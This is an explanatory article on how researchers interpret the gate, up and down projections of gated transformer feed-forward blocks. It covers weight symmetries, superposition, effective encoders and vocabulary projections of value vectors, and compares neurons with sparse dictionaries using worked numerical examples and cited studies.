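# Interpreting Transformer Feed-Forward Blocks: Gate, Up and Down Projections Compared with Sparse Dictionaries

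## What a feed-forward block computes

A feed-forward block, or MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), is one of the two parts of every layer in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. The other part, attention, moves information between positions in the text. The MLP block processes each position separately. It expands the vector there into thousands of numbers, then compresses those into a new vector of the original size. MLP blocks also hold most of the weights. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) reports that they account for around 80% of all parameters in LLaMA2-70B and Mistral-7B.

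Researchers can interpret a trained feed-forward block by reading its weights one hidden unit (neuron) at a time. They can also train a second, wider network to imitate the block or its activations, and explain the block through the units that network learns. Both approaches start from the same few formulas.

### From the residual stream into the block

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Every attention and MLP block then adds its output to that vector. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and, at any depth, equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, one more matrix turns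 the stream into a score for each possible next token.

The MLP block does not read the stream raw. A normalisation step comes first, and in most recent open models this is RMSNorm, which divides the stream vector r by its root-mean-square size:

x = γ ⊙ r / RMS(r), where RMS(r) = √((r₁² + … + r_d²)/d)

Here d is the width of the stream, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and γ holds one learned gain per coordinate. LayerNorm, the older alternative, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. The gains only stretch the axes, so an analyst can fold them into the matrices that multiply x. The division still has to be accounted for. Doubling the length of r leaves x unchanged, so the block responds to the direction of the stream and not to its size. A component of fixed size also contributes less to x once other layers' additions have made r longer.

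The original transformer of 2017 had an ungated block with two weight matrices:

y = W_down φ(W_in x)

The function φ acts on each number separately. It was originally ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Later models often used GELU or Swish, which are smooth functions similar to ReLU that dip slightly below zero for negative inputs. Swish(z), also called SiLU, is z times the sigmoid of z. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

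Most current models use a gated block instead, with three matrices, the gate, up and down projections:

y = W_down (φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The idea came from the gated linear unit (GLU), which Dauphin and colleagues introduced in 2016 as a product of two linear projections, one passed through a sigmoid. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, used such products in the transformer's MLP block with several choices of φ: ReLU gives ReGLU, GELU gives GEGLU and Swish gives SwiGLU. Gating adds a third matrix, so he cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count equal. After 524,288 training steps on a fill-in-the-gap task, the ungated ReLU model had a held-out log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.677, against 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU. The differences are small but look real, since repeated shorter runs of the same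 model varied by only about 0.004 to 0.010 for these three designs. Surprisingly, the bilinear variant, which has no φ, still reached 1.648, so much of the benefit seems to come from multiplying two projections rather than from the choice of φ.

Shazeer did not explain why gated blocks work well and credited their success to "divine benevolence". Six years later, the theoretical reasons remain poorly understood, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Model developers still adopted these blocks. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen use SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), and Google's Gemma models use GEGLU.

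### One vector per neuron

The matrix formula hides a simple structure. Neuron number i owns row i of the gate projection, row i of the up projection and column i of the down projection. Call these three vectors w_gate, w_up and w_down. Each has as many entries as the residual stream. For a given input the neuron computes two dot products and multiplies them:

g = w_gate·x,  u = w_up·x,  a = φ(g)u

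The number a is the neuron's activation. Multiplying a matrix by a vector means adding up the matrix's columns, each weighted by one entry of the vector, so the output of the whole block is

y = a₁w_down,₁ + a₂w_down,₂ + … + aₙw_down,ₙ

Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by an activation a that depends on the input. There are no cross terms between neurons. The only nonlinear step in the block is computing each neuron's a from its gate value g and up value u.

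For a SwiGLU neuron with g = 2 and u = −3, Swish(2) is about 1.76, so a is about −5.28 and the neuron subtracts about 5.28 times w_down from the stream. An ungated GELU neuron can subtract at most about 0.17 times w_down, because GELU never falls below about −0.17.

For a sense of scale, Google's Gemma 3 4B has a residual stream of width 2,560 and 10,240 neurons in each layer's MLP block. One neuron thus has 3 × 2,560 = 7,680 weights, and one block has about 79 million. (Gemma 3 also normalises y before adding it to the stream. That puts all the neurons' contributions through one shared rescaling and leaves the sum intact.)

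*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older reading of this sum as a memory. In that reading, the input matches some stored keys more strongly than others, and the block returns each key's value in proportion to the strength of its match. This is why w_down is called a value vector.

Papers use conflicting names for the gate and up projections. Ye and colleagues call the matrix inside Swish the key matrix and the plain linear one, which is the up projection here, the "gating matrix". *MosaicBERT* (2023), on a text encoder with GELU gating, also describes the linear matrix as gating the GELU branch. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) calls the up projection a "key" and the gate a "query". Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from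 Their Input-Output Functionality*, keep the word "gate" but call w_up the linear input.

| Source | Inside φ (here: gate) | Outside φ (here: up) | Output (here: down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Gate-Proj | Up-Proj | Down-Proj |
| Shazeer | W | V | W₂ |
| Gerstner and Schütze | gate | linear input | output |
| Ye and colleagues | key | gating matrix | value |
| *MosaicBERT* | W₁ | V, the gating matrix | W₂ |
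| *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* | query | key | value |

The gate and up projections are easy to confuse when the activation function φ is Swish. In the original GLU, the sigmoid branch lay between 0 and 1, so it scaled down the other branch. Swish has no upper limit, so either factor can look like the one that scales the other. The gate projection is the matrix inside φ.

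### Three changes that leave the function intact

Different weights can compute exactly the same block. Three such changes matter for interpretation, and all three follow from the sum above.

The simplest way to change the weights without changing the block's output is to reorder the neurons. Applying the same permutation to the rows of the gate and up projections and the columns of the down projection only changes the order in which the neurons' contributions are summed. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, prove this for SwiGLU blocks and note that it holds for any block whose nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately.

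Negating both w_up and w_down also leaves a gated neuron's output unchanged, because the activation and the value vector both change sign and their product stays the same. The neuron from the example would then have an activation of +5.28 and a value vector pointing in the opposite direction. Sweeney (2026) explains in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that ungated blocks lack this symmetry because the minus sign would have to pass through φ, and for ReLU, GELU and Swish, φ(−z) does not equal −φ(z).

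Finally, one can multiply w_up by any nonzero number c and divide w_down by c without changing the neuron's output. With c = 10, the example neuron has an activation of −52.8 and a value vector a tenth as long. A similar rescaling works in ungated ReLU blocks for positive c but not in ungated GELU blocks, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out.

The sign flip and the rescaling do not involve the gate projection. Doubling w_gate does not double Swish(g), so no fixed change to the other weights can undo it; *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) makes this point for SwiGLU. The gate and up projections also can't be swapped. With g = −3 and u = 2, the example neuron's activation would be about −0.28 instead of −5.28. The two projections have different roles, and how they jointly determine when a neuron fires needs a separate analysis.

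These freedoms limit what anyone can say about a neuron. Its index carries no information, and the sign of its activation is meaningful only together with the direction of w_down. An activation of 50 in one neuron may have less effect than an activation of 5 in another. In one version of their method, Ye and colleagues correct for this by rescaling every value vector to length one and multiplying the activation by the vector's original length. The product a·w_down needs no correction because none of the three changes affects it.

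Rewriting a model in equivalent weights can change the size of its gradients, a common measure of how important each part is. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that suitable rescalings can produce any ranking of the parts as long as the gradients are not zero. The proof covers the up and down weights of SwiGLU neurons. In his most drastic experiment, on attention heads, two versions of a trained sentiment classifier made identical predictions, but pruning each by its own gradient ranking left one with 94.84% accuracy and the other with 50.92%.

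### Why the neuron axes are special

Few changes are permitted, and the most important one excluded is rotation. The residual stream does allow rotation. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. (With RMSNorm, this requires folding in the gains first.) No coordinate of the stream is special by design.

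The same trick fails inside the block because ReLU treats each axis separately, and a rotation mixes the axes. Suppose two hidden units receive the values (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the values become (√2, 0), ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The entry-by-entry product in a gated block has the same effect, as Lau and Su note, so an arbitrary rotation of the neurons would generally change the output of even a bilinear block, which has no φ.

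*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. A privileged basis is a reason to look at individual neurons, since training may align meaningful properties with them, but it doesn't guarantee this alignment. Individual coordinates of the residual stream can also stand out, even though the architecture doesn't single them out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports this in real models and tentatively attributes it to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate.

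### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this word is a colour". Researchers usually model it as a direction, and the further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. The definition of a feature is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as arbitrary functions of the input, which would include meaningless mixtures, or as properties that humans understand, which would exclude anything we have no concept for. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

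Many neurons in real models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Place their directions 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-pointed star:

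f₁ = (1, 0),  f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, the stored vector is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which correctly leaves only the first feature active. If the first two features occur together, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features come out at half strength. If all three occur together, their vectors cancel to zero and the features can't be recovered.

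Storing more features than there are dimensions helps only when the features are rare. If three features each appear independently in 5% of inputs, two or more coincide in about 0.7% of inputs, but if each appears in 50%, they coincide half the time. Elhage and colleagues saw the effect of rarity in small networks trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

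If we treat the two coordinates of the star as two neurons, the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so both are polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Two features at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neuron axes would also make both neurons respond to both features, yet the features would not overlap, and a change of axes would separate them perfectly. In superposition, no choice of two axes can separate three features, and an analyst needs more directions than there are neurons. Some overlap is unavoidable in the residual stream, because the 10,240 value vectors of a single Gemma 3 4B block cannot all be at right angles to each other in 2,560 dimensions. Whether the block's neurons also represent more features than there are neurons is a separate, empirical question.

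A sparse dictionary is a separate network trained to express a model's activations, or a block's output, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The two main kinds are the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds an activation vector from itself, and the transcoder, which uses the block's input to predict its output.

Dictionaries became the standard tool because researchers thought neurons were too polysemantic to be basic units. But a dictionary is a second network with its own weights that only approximates the block, whereas the sum over the block's neurons is exact. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) reopened the question of whether neurons or learned features explain the block better by asking what transcoders contribute that the neurons do not already provide.

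## How the gate and up projections decide when a neuron fires

A SwiGLU neuron has a large activation when its gate value g is well above zero and its up value u is far from zero in either direction. To see why, suppose a neuron reads only two coordinates, with w_gate = (1, 0) and w_up = (0, 1). Then g is the first coordinate of the input x and u is the second.

| Input x | Swish(g) | u | Activation a |
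|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 |
| (3, −2) | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 |
| (−0.5, 2) | −0.19 | 2 | −0.38 |
| (−3, 2) | −0.14 | 2 | −0.28 |

The inputs (3, 2) and (3, −2) open the gate equally far. The neuron adds 5.7 times w_down to the residual stream for the first and subtracts the same amount for the second. When g is negative, very little gets through, but the activation isn't exactly zero as it would be with ReLU.

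### Strong activations of both signs

Trained models use a gated neuron's ability to subtract its value vector. Gerstner and Schütze describe one example, neuron 10972 in layer 30 of the open model OLMo-7B. Its gate value is high if the residual stream does not yet point towards "when" as the next word. If the stream also contains time-related words, u is negative, and the negative activation promotes "when". Without such words, u is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further. Many of the largest negative activations occur on "at" in places where the next word should be "once". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the training data included machine-paraphrased text with "when" in place of "once".

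Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at how activations are distributed in Gemma 3 4B, which uses GELU instead of Swish (the two are almost identical for large g). In the layer-22 neuron they plot, the distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails on both sides. Nearly all the strong activations have positive g, and positive and negative u are about equally common among them. Strong activations rarely have negative g because Swish never falls below about −0.28, so an activation of size 5.7 with negative g would require u to exceed 20 in size.

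The even split between signs does not hold for every neuron. Gerstner and Schütze studied six OLMo neurons in detail. For many of them, the largest activation of one sign was much bigger than the largest of the other, and often easier to interpret.

Shabalin and Piotrowski count each gated neuron as two units because its positive and negative activations occur in different contexts and write opposite directions. One unit has activation max(a, 0) and writes w_down, and the other has activation max(−a, 0) and writes −w_down. This sign-splitting loses no information and turns the 10,240 neurons of a Gemma 3 4B block into 20,480 units. A neuron's sign is arbitrary, but flipping it only swaps the two units.

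Activations vary continuously, so an analyst has to choose where "firing" begins. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep the 32, 64 or 128 largest activations at each token in a layer and set the rest to zero. A single cutoff for the whole model would not work well, because in Qwen 3 the smallest activation kept grows about tenfold from early to late layers. The ranking also depends on the arbitrary scale of each neuron's w_up.

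### Small negative gate values

Swish reaches its lowest point at g ≈ −1.28 and rises back towards zero as g becomes more negative. With u = 2, the example neuron's activation is −0.38 at g = −0.5, −0.56 at g = −1.28, −0.28 at g = −3 and about −0.001 at g = −10. A mildly negative gate value therefore lets through a little of u with its sign reversed, while a very negative one shuts the neuron off almost completely.

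Researchers have often ignored the small negative values of Swish and GELU and treated both functions as smooth versions of ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze found that this seems wrong for neuron 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B. The neuron's value vector points away from the word "again", so a negative activation promotes "again". On tokens such as "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, g is slightly negative and u is positive, and the resulting weak negative activation reinforces "again". With ReLU in place of Swish, the neuron would do nothing there. This interpretation is based on one neuron's weights and activations, and Gerstner and Schütze did not test it by intervening on the neuron.

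Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, intervened on many neurons at once. They ranked neurons by how far the distribution of each one's gate values departs from a bell curve, measured by Wasserstein distance. They then clamped every negative g to zero in the top-ranked neurons, which silences a neuron on those inputs and leaves it unchanged on all others. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while Qwen3 8B required 5% for the same effect. Clamping random neurons did far less damage. To match the damage from the top 1%, they had to clamp roughly 20% of the most bell-shaped neurons in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral.

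The damage was also specific. Kong and colleagues tested grammar by checking which of two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, the model gave a higher probability. Accuracy fell sharply when they clamped the top 1% of neurons but not when they clamped the much larger control group. On eight benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, clamping the control group hurt Llama more, raising errors by an average of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the top 1%.

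Such small values may matter so much because GELU can preserve differences between negative pre-activations. Kong and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia 1.4B, a model with ungated GELU blocks, and looked for pairs of similar inputs that the neuron maps far apart, such as one at the word "for" and one at "the". In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was further below zero. GELU sends that one almost to zero and keeps some of the other, so the outputs still differ. In a gated block, u then multiplies GELU's output. An analyst who looks only at a neuron's strongest activations will miss this behaviour.

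### Two vectors that test for one concept

The two projections often seem to test for the same thing, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking, rather than dividing into a condition and a content as the "when" neuron suggests. In 12 models, they found that the cosine between w_gate and w_up is close to zero for most neurons, with outliers in almost every layer. Orthogonal vectors can still represent related concepts, because both can resemble a third vector. In the worked example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1).

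Checking the input against two different reading vectors narrows the set of inputs that fire the neuron. If both vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would fire for every input with a positive first coordinate, which is half of the plane. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), it has strong positive activations only where both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. Within that quarter, it is also more selective than an ungated neuron that uses the dot product with (1, 1). If an input of fixed length along (1, 1) is turned 30 degrees within the plane, the product gu drops to 50% of its maximum, while the dot product drops only to 87%.

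Gerstner and Schütze identified the concepts by comparing each weight vector with the output directions of the words in the vocabulary, and by collecting strong activations from 20 million tokens of OLMo's training data. They report these examples of double checking:

- Neuron 9766 in layer 28 promotes "well" when both reading vectors indicate that "well" is already a likely next word. Its strongest activation in the sample is on "Oh", just before ", well".
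- In neuron 10900 of layer 29, both vectors test for words like "today" and "nowadays" and for the absence of "these". The neuron then promotes "these", which makes sense before "days".
- Neuron 4180 in layer 29 promotes "there". Both vectors respond to different aspects of an expected place word, and the strongest activation is on "here or".

These neurons are persuasive examples, but they come from the last few layers, and Gerstner and Schütze chose them because they expected them to be interpretable. The near-zero cosines are weak evidence by themselves because w_gate and w_up would be almost orthogonal by chance. Two random vectors with 2,560 entries have a typical cosine of about 0.02. The evidence for double checking is that both vectors resemble the same words.

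Orthogonal reading vectors also allow the neuron to subtract its value vector as well as add it. If w_gate and w_up were identical, a would equal g·Swish(g), which is never negative, so the neuron could never subtract.

Some neurons do have aligned reading vectors, such as the "again" neuron, where the cosine between them is −0.72. In *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) trained models on up to 2 trillion tokens with 8-bit numbers. They traced instabilities late in training to SwiGLU amplifying outliers, which they linked to the alignment of its weights. This is consistent with the algebra. If the lengths of the reading vectors and the input are fixed, the largest possible value of gu is twice as high when the reading vectors are parallel as when they are orthogonal.

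### Effective encoders

A learned dictionary feature usually has one encoder direction, while a gated neuron has two reading vectors. To compare them, Shabalin and Piotrowski reduce each sign-split neuron to a single direction, its effective encoder. They start from the gradient of a with respect to x, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the activation fastest. By the product rule,

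∇a = φ′(g)u·w_gate + φ(g)·w_up

When g is well above zero, φ(g) is close to g and the slope φ′(g) is close to 1, so

∇a ≈ u·w_gate + g·w_up

If g and u are positive and of similar size, the gradient points roughly along w_up + w_gate. At the input (3, 2), the exact gradient is (2.18, 2.86), about 8 degrees from (1, 1).

If u is negative and similar in size to g, the gradient points along w_up − w_gate, which Shabalin and Piotrowski call the negative effective encoder. Moving along the gradient raises a, which here brings it back towards zero. Inputs that make a more negative, and so turn on the negative unit, lie in the opposite direction, along w_gate − w_up. The example input (3, −2) is close to this direction, (1, −1).

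An identity from school algebra gives the same two directions without calculus:

gu = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²)/4

g + u is the dot product of x with w_gate + w_up, and g − u is its dot product with w_gate − w_up. Since gu = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²)/4, the product gu is large and positive when x lies mostly along the sum of the two vectors, and large and negative when x lies mostly along their difference. For g = 3 and u = 2, the identity gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6, close to the true activation of 5.7. The product is the same for x and −x, but Swish removes that symmetry, so g = −3 and u = −2 produce an activation of only 0.28.

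In a double-checking neuron, the gate and up vectors detect the same concept, and their sum represents it. Their difference can represent something else, which is a good reason to interpret the neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

The identity also shows what a single direction leaves out. The inputs (2.5, 2.5), (3, 2), (4, 1) and (4.9, 0.1) all have a dot product of 5 with (1, 1), so a unit with (1, 1) as its only encoder would give them all the same activation. The gated neuron's activations are 5.8, 5.7, 3.9 and 0.5. The approximation fails completely at g = 0, where the exact gradient is half of u·w_gate, so whether the neuron starts to fire depends on the gate direction alone. Effective encoders describe strong activations in which g and u are balanced.

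Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether that balance occurs in practice. They sampled 300 neurons from layers 15, 20 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B and computed each neuron's average gradient direction over its strong activations. The averages roughly matched w_up + w_gate and w_up − w_gate. This supports the shorthand for the middle and later layers of one model.

The block's function does not determine the direction of w_up + w_gate. Multiplying w_up by 10 and dividing w_down by 10 leaves the block's output unchanged. The gradient at (3, 2) becomes (21.8, 28.6), which is ten times as long but has the same direction. The sum, however, changes from (1, 1) to (1, 10), which points almost along w_up alone. With other scaling factors, it can point anywhere between the two reading vectors. A researcher who uses this sum as the effective encoder could therefore compute different encoders for two models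 that behave identically.

The claim that a neuron's two effective encoders are nearly orthogonal has the same weakness. Shabalin and Piotrowski derive it from the near-orthogonality of w_up and w_gate. But the dot product of the effective encoders, w_up + w_gate and w_up − w_gate, is |w_up|² − |w_gate|². This is zero only if w_up and w_gate are equally long, whatever the angle between them. After the tenfold rescaling, the effective encoders are (1, 10) and (−1, 10), with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

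Scaling both reading vectors to length one before adding or subtracting them removes the problem. Among all inputs of a given length, gu is largest along the sum of the two unit vectors, and no positive rescaling of w_up changes that sum. A negative factor swaps the roles of the sum and the difference. Fixed length is a natural condition after RMSNorm with the gains folded in. Swish shifts the best direction slightly towards w_gate, so that for inputs as long as (3, 2) it lies 43 degrees from w_gate instead of 45. The shorthand w_up ± w_gate is accurate when the reading vectors have similar lengths, which is easy to check.

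### Does the gate only select?

For strong activations, if φ(g) is close to g, then a is close to gu, and g and u play the same part. In a bilinear block, which has no φ, they are fully interchangeable. The formula therefore gives little support, for strong activations, to the common description that the gate controls how much passes and the up projection controls what passes. One difference is that only u can switch a strong activation from adding to subtracting. The two projections might still have different roles in trained models, but finding out would take an experiment.

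*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses 250 pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, one true and the other false, like "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." The study defines a truth axis at a given layer as the main direction along which the paired residual-stream vectors differ. Vicidomini scores the axis by AUC, the probability that a random true sentence lies further along it than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The score peaks at a middle layer and usually declines afterwards. MLP blocks contribute to the decline, since switching them off in the three layers after the peak raised the score by 0.05 to 0.21 in nine models.

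To find out which branch is responsible, Vicidomini froze one branch at a time in those three layers, at the sentence's last token. Freezing the gate replaces φ(g) in both sentences with the average of its two values, and freezing the up branch does the same with u. The frozen branch then has the same value for the true and false sentences, while the rest of the block runs as usual. Suppose a pair of sentences gives the worked neuron the inputs (g, u) = (3, 2) and (3, −2). The whole difference in activation then comes from u, so freezing the up branch removes it. If the inputs are (3, 2) and (−3, 2) instead, the whole difference comes from the gate.

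| Model | Change in AUC, gate frozen | Change in AUC, up branch frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.040 | +0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.008 | +0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.028 | +0.123 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.056 | +0.122 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +0.045 | +0.114 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.032 | +0.068 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +0.113 | +0.103 |

In six of the seven models, freezing the up branch restored at least twice as much of the truth signal as freezing the gate. In the seventh, TinyLlama, the two effects were nearly equal. Vicidomini had expected the gate to be responsible and reports that the data contradict this.

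The sampling error of a single AUC is about 0.022 at this sample size, so most of the gate effects are hard to distinguish from zero, though all seven are positive and TinyLlama's is too large to dismiss. The experiment covers one property, true versus false, in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and at one token position. Averaging g before the activation function, instead of φ(g) after it, reverses the sign of the result. The up branch seems to carry more of the true-versus-false content in most of these models. A gate that only selected neurons, in the same way for both sentences, would not produce an effect like TinyLlama's.

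The gate might also amplify u, since Swish has no upper limit. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* tests whether models need this amplification by replacing Swish with MemGLU, c·tanh(g)/cosh(g), where c is a constant set before training. This function peaks at g ≈ 0.88 and then falls towards zero, so a very high gate value turns the neuron off again. With the values of c used, the gate factor never exceeds about 0.35, so a large activation requires a large u.

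Replacing SwiGLU with MemGLU made almost no difference to prediction error. Over three paired training runs at each size, the MemGLU models' average loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's at 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher at 30 million. But models already trained with SwiGLU depend on high gate values. In the 30-million-parameter model, only 5% of gate values exceed 0.88, but they account for 55% of the total squared activation. Capping Swish at about 0.62, its output for a gate value of 0.88, still lets the gate open but stops higher values from amplifying the neuron's output further. This raised the model's loss from 3.55 to about 3.68, and setting the gate to zero above that point raised it to about 4.51.

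The gate in a trained SwiGLU model scales activations as well as selecting neurons, but a gated block can learn to do without the scaling. Effective encoders also depend on this scaling, since they require φ(g) to keep growing like g. In a MemGLU block, w_up + w_gate would not be the direction of strongest response. The models were tiny by current standards and trained on at most 500 million tokens. Capping and removal both did more harm in the larger model, so models with billions of parameters may rely more heavily on high gate values.

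## What the down projection writes into the residual stream

Whenever a neuron fires, it writes along the same direction, its value vector w_down. An analyst who knew how the rest of the model uses that direction would know what the neuron contributes. Analysts usually try to find this out by translating the direction into words from the model's vocabulary.

### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron associates a pattern in the preceding text with the words that tend to follow it. The neuron's input weights, called the key, match the pattern, and its value vector favours those words. In their example, the key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and the value vector favours "while".

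The name comes from neural memory networks, which use softmax to make the weights on the values add up to one, so a strong match with one key lowers the weights on all the other values. An ungated MLP block applies φ to each match separately, so any number of neurons can fire strongly at once.

Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model with ungated ReLU blocks of 4,096 neurons, trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 neurons, ten per layer, and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65% to 80% of the sentence beginnings. Up to layer 9, most were surface patterns, such as text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 on, more concerned meaning,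 such as text about television shows.

This is good evidence that strong activations have recognisable causes, but weaker evidence that each neuron has a single function. Some of the patterns counted in the 3.6 figure overlap. For one neuron in layer 5, for example, the annotator listed both "ends with the word 'press'" and "press/news related". Only one student examined each neuron, and nobody annotated random directions for comparison.

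### From a value vector to a ranked list of words

The matrix that turns the final residual stream into next-token scores is called the unembedding matrix. It has one row per token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the normalised stream. The neuron adds a·w_down to the stream, so if we ignore everything that happens in between, it changes the token's score by

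a × (the token's row · w_down)

The dot product in brackets does not depend on the input. Computing it for every token and sorting the results gives the neuron's ranked list, and the activation a scales every value in that list.

Suppose the example neuron from the previous section has the value vector (0.2, −0.1), and the vocabulary has five tokens. The neuron's activations were 5.7 for the input (3, 2) and −5.7 for the input (3, −2).

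| Token | Unembedding row | Dot product with w_down | Score change, a = 5.7 | Score change, a = −5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, −1) | 0.3 | +1.71 | −1.71 |
| coffee | (1, 0) | 0.2 | +1.14 | −1.14 |
| the | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| snow | (−1, 0) | −0.2 | −1.14 | +1.14 |
| rain | (−1, 1) | −0.3 | −1.71 | +1.71 |

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, so an increase of 1.71 multiplies the odds of "tea" against "the" by e^1.71, or about 5.5. If a neuron raised all five scores by the same amount, the probabilities would not change, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

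In a ReLU block, activations are never negative, so the words a neuron promotes are always at the top of its list and the words it suppresses are at the bottom. The gated example neuron promotes drink words on one input and weather words on the other, so someone who read only the top of its list would miss the weather words. The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B is a real case, with the word it promotes at the bottom of its list. Which end of a gated neuron's list is the top depends on the neuron's sign, which is arbitrary.

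### Do the lists match what neurons do?

In the 2020 experiments, Geva and colleagues tested whether value vectors store the words that follow a pattern. They checked how often the top token on a neuron's list was the actual next word after the text that activates the neuron most. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, but agreement rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess from a vocabulary of about 270,000 words. The test is strict because only one exact word after one particular sentence beginning counts as a match. Even so, only a small minority of neurons fit the description of a literal memory of patterns and next words.

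The top token matched the next word more often when the value vector gave it a high probability. Among the 100 value vectors that gave the highest probability to a single token, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 had a top token that matched the next word after at least one of their 50 strongest triggers. For one neuron in layer 15, whose top token was "each", the match rate was 68%.

The block's output also depends on many neurons together. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the summed output was not the top token of any single neuron in that layer.

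Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) relaxed the requirement in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* by asking whether the top 30 tokens of a value vector share a concept, whatever the next word is. One GPT-2 neuron's list begins with "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". Annotators examined 160 value vectors from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, marking any pattern that covered at least four of the 30 tokens.

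| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of the whole block | 19.7% | 11.8% |

(The figures for value vectors and block outputs leave out concepts that consist of very common words or punctuation.)

The random vectors are an important control because people also find patterns in meaningless lists. In both models, the share of top tokens that fitted a concept was more than twice as high for value vectors as for random ones. The sum of all the neurons' contributions was much harder to interpret than the individual contributions, which supports analysing neurons separately. Still, nearly two thirds of the value vectors' top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed some concepts, since many tokens are rare words or fragments of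 words.

They also examined how a block changes the top candidate for the next token. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they took the ten largest contributions in each layer and recorded how much each changed a given token's score. When a block moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, the changes to that token's score averaged +1.3, and the largest averaged +8.5. When a block displaced the top candidate, the changes to that candidate's score averaged only 0.1. So a top candidate usually loses its place because other tokens' scores rise, and direct suppression plays a smaller part.

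In the last few layers, by contrast, some of the largest contributions push the leading candidate down sharply. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found many neurons in late layers that promote or suppress a coherent set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns. The suppressing neurons tend to be in later layers than the promoting ones. One suppressing neuron lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

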